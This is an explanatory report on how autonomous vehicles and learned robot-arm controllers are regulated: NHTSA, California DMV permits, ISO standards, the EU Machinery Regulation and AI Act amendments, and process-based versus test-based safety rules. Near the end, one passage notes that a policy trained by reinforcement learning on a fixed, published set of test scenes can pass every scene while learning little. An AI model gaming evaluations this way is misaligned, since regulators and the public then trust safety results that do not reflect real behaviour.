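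A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards, for example because it has no brake pedal, needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of granting these. The manufacturer starts under an authorisation suited to what its vehicles can currently do, perhaps driving at low speed in a small area. NHTSA can widen or change the terms later. These terms can make part of the operational design domain a legal limit, but only for vehicles that need an exemption.

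Under a 2021 order, NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes soon after learning of them. Before then, it often learned of crashes from the news. The order doesn't cover violations without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

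### California's permits

California requires companies to get permission before they operate autonomous vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* confirms their adoption, with some provisions taking effect later than others. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

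In California, a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles per stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The application must describe the safety case, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

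The mileage requirement helps find gross faults, but it is too low to give a good estimate of the injury-crash rate. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash supports only the claim that the rate is below 60 per million miles, whereas the rate expected of human drivers in Waymo's comparison is about 3.8. Judging safety therefore depends mostly on the safety case and on how well the DMV's reviewers understand it.

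The DMV can also restrict a company after approving it. In November, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, CBS News reported. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. If the state publishes these notices, they could provide the count of violations that crash figures leave out.

### Robot arms and the Machinery Regulation

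ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into working cells. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. Each function needs a performance level that covers the whole path from the sensor to the brakes.

A learned policy such as π0.5 can move the arm freely within the limits these functions enforce, so it needs no performance level of its own. But if a learned detector triggers the stop, it is part of the safety function, and the same problem arises as in a car. Engineers establish a performance level mainly from hardware failure rates and how the software was developed, and neither measures how often a network misses a person when nothing has malfunctioned.

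The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. For most machines, manufacturers assess the design themselves, keep a technical file and sign a declaration that the machine complies. If the EU lists a standard as "harmonised", a machine that meets it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of the science, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

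The regulation has special rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it links to machine learning. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Records of its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. The first requirement is close to what a safety layer does, since the layer can enforce a fixed boundary on movement regardless of what the policy proposes.

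A safety component with self-evolving behaviour also needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. It is less clear whether this includes a detector whose parameters the manufacturer freezes before sale, since one could argue either that the detector no longer evolves or that it evolved during training. A manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body early, because the answer determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the detector.

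A factory that retrains a machine's policy after sale can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard that needs new protection. The risk assessment still has to cover an arm retrained on 430 new demonstrations, even if the training was quick.

### What the AI Act now requires of machines

The EU's AI Act was going to add a second set of requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

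In principle, a manufacturer will therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the change came late in the negotiations and was disputed for a long time. It avoids duplicate paperwork, but for up to 18 months after January 2027, a learned safety component may have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's much shorter rules on learning systems.

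The amendments also define a safety component more precisely, as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The safety layer meets the first test, and a detector that feeds it meets the second, even if its maker sold it as a general-purpose camera product. Whether the learned policy counts depends on whether the safety layer covers every serious hazard. If it does, a bad proposal endangers nobody, but a policy that can pick up a knife may create a hazard the layer doesn't cover.

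EU civil aviation law covers drones. The amendments to that law require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules for AI safety components.

### One person detector in a car and on an arm

Suppose a company has trained a camera-based network to find people, frozen it, and wants to sell it for both driverless cars and factory arms. In each case, the detector tells the safety layer where people are:

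| | Driverless car | Factory arm in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What it must find | A person at 25 m or more, in all permitted weather and light | Any part of a person within about 2 m, including someone crouching behind a pallet |
| Analysis of hazards | Integrity level (ISO 26262) and triggering conditions (ISO 21448) | Risk assessment and a performance level for the stop function (ISO 10218) |
| Evidence about the network | Data, training, tests and tools (ISO/PAS 8800) | Technical file, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |
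| Overall argument | Safety case (ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600) | Technical file and declaration of conformity |
| Outside check before use | An approval authority in the EU, the DMV in California, and no federal approval for an otherwise compliant US car | A notified body, if the detector counts as self-evolving |
| Checks after release | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Market inspectors, and a year of decision records if the detector counts as self-evolving |

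The company can reuse the network but much less of the evidence, because detecting thirty thousand pedestrians on roads does little to show that the network can detect a hand reaching round a gripper. The two customers may also choose different confidence thresholds, which would change the miss rate.

An easier option for the arm's designer is to leave the protective stop to a certified laser scanner and use the camera only to slow the arm early. If the detector can never switch off or shrink the scanner's field, it is probably not a safety component, so it needs only ordinary testing and no notified body has to examine it.

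No certified scanner can do the same for a car at 15 m/s, because the car must detect people much farther away and predict where they will walk. The detector therefore remains part of the safety function, and the hardest claim to support in the safety case is that it misses few enough people. A manufacturer that sells only in the United States might never have to show anyone the evidence for that claim before release, unless a state requires it.

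### Checking the process or testing the machine

Critics say process-based standards focus more on how a company works than on how its machine behaves. A team can complete every required review and document and still release a detector that misses people in dark coats. Two companies could also meet the same standard with very different miss rates, and an outsider could not compare them.

The UN rules are open to this criticism. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that they emphasise a safety case and do not prescribe a single measure of performance. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes its advocacy director calling them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would rely even more on process,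 regulating AI in vehicles through a company's management system instead of technical requirements.

NHTSA is taking the opposite approach. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of specific driving behaviours, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. Autonomous vehicles have had trouble with construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes, and a test could cover each.

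The reply to the critics is that companies can train for a fixed test. If a regulator publishes 50 scenes, a developer can run reinforcement learning in those scenes until the policy passes them all, yet learn little about how it handles any other scene. A test also can't include hazards its designers never thought of, whereas a good process makes the company look for them. A single permitted miss rate would also be too strict for a slow robot arm with a scanner and too lax for a car without a second sensor.

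That is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a safety case still needs numbers. Waymo had a careful review process, and its cars still drove past school buses. A varied and partly secret set of test scenes might have revealed the problem before release. Regulators could require both a safety case and independent tests. The developer would state the miss rate in the worst permitted condition, the error bound and the longest latency, and an independent laboratory would try to disprove those figures on scenes the developer had never seen. An audit of the company's process can't produce the figures, but it can establish whether anyone dropped unfavorable recordings from the test set.
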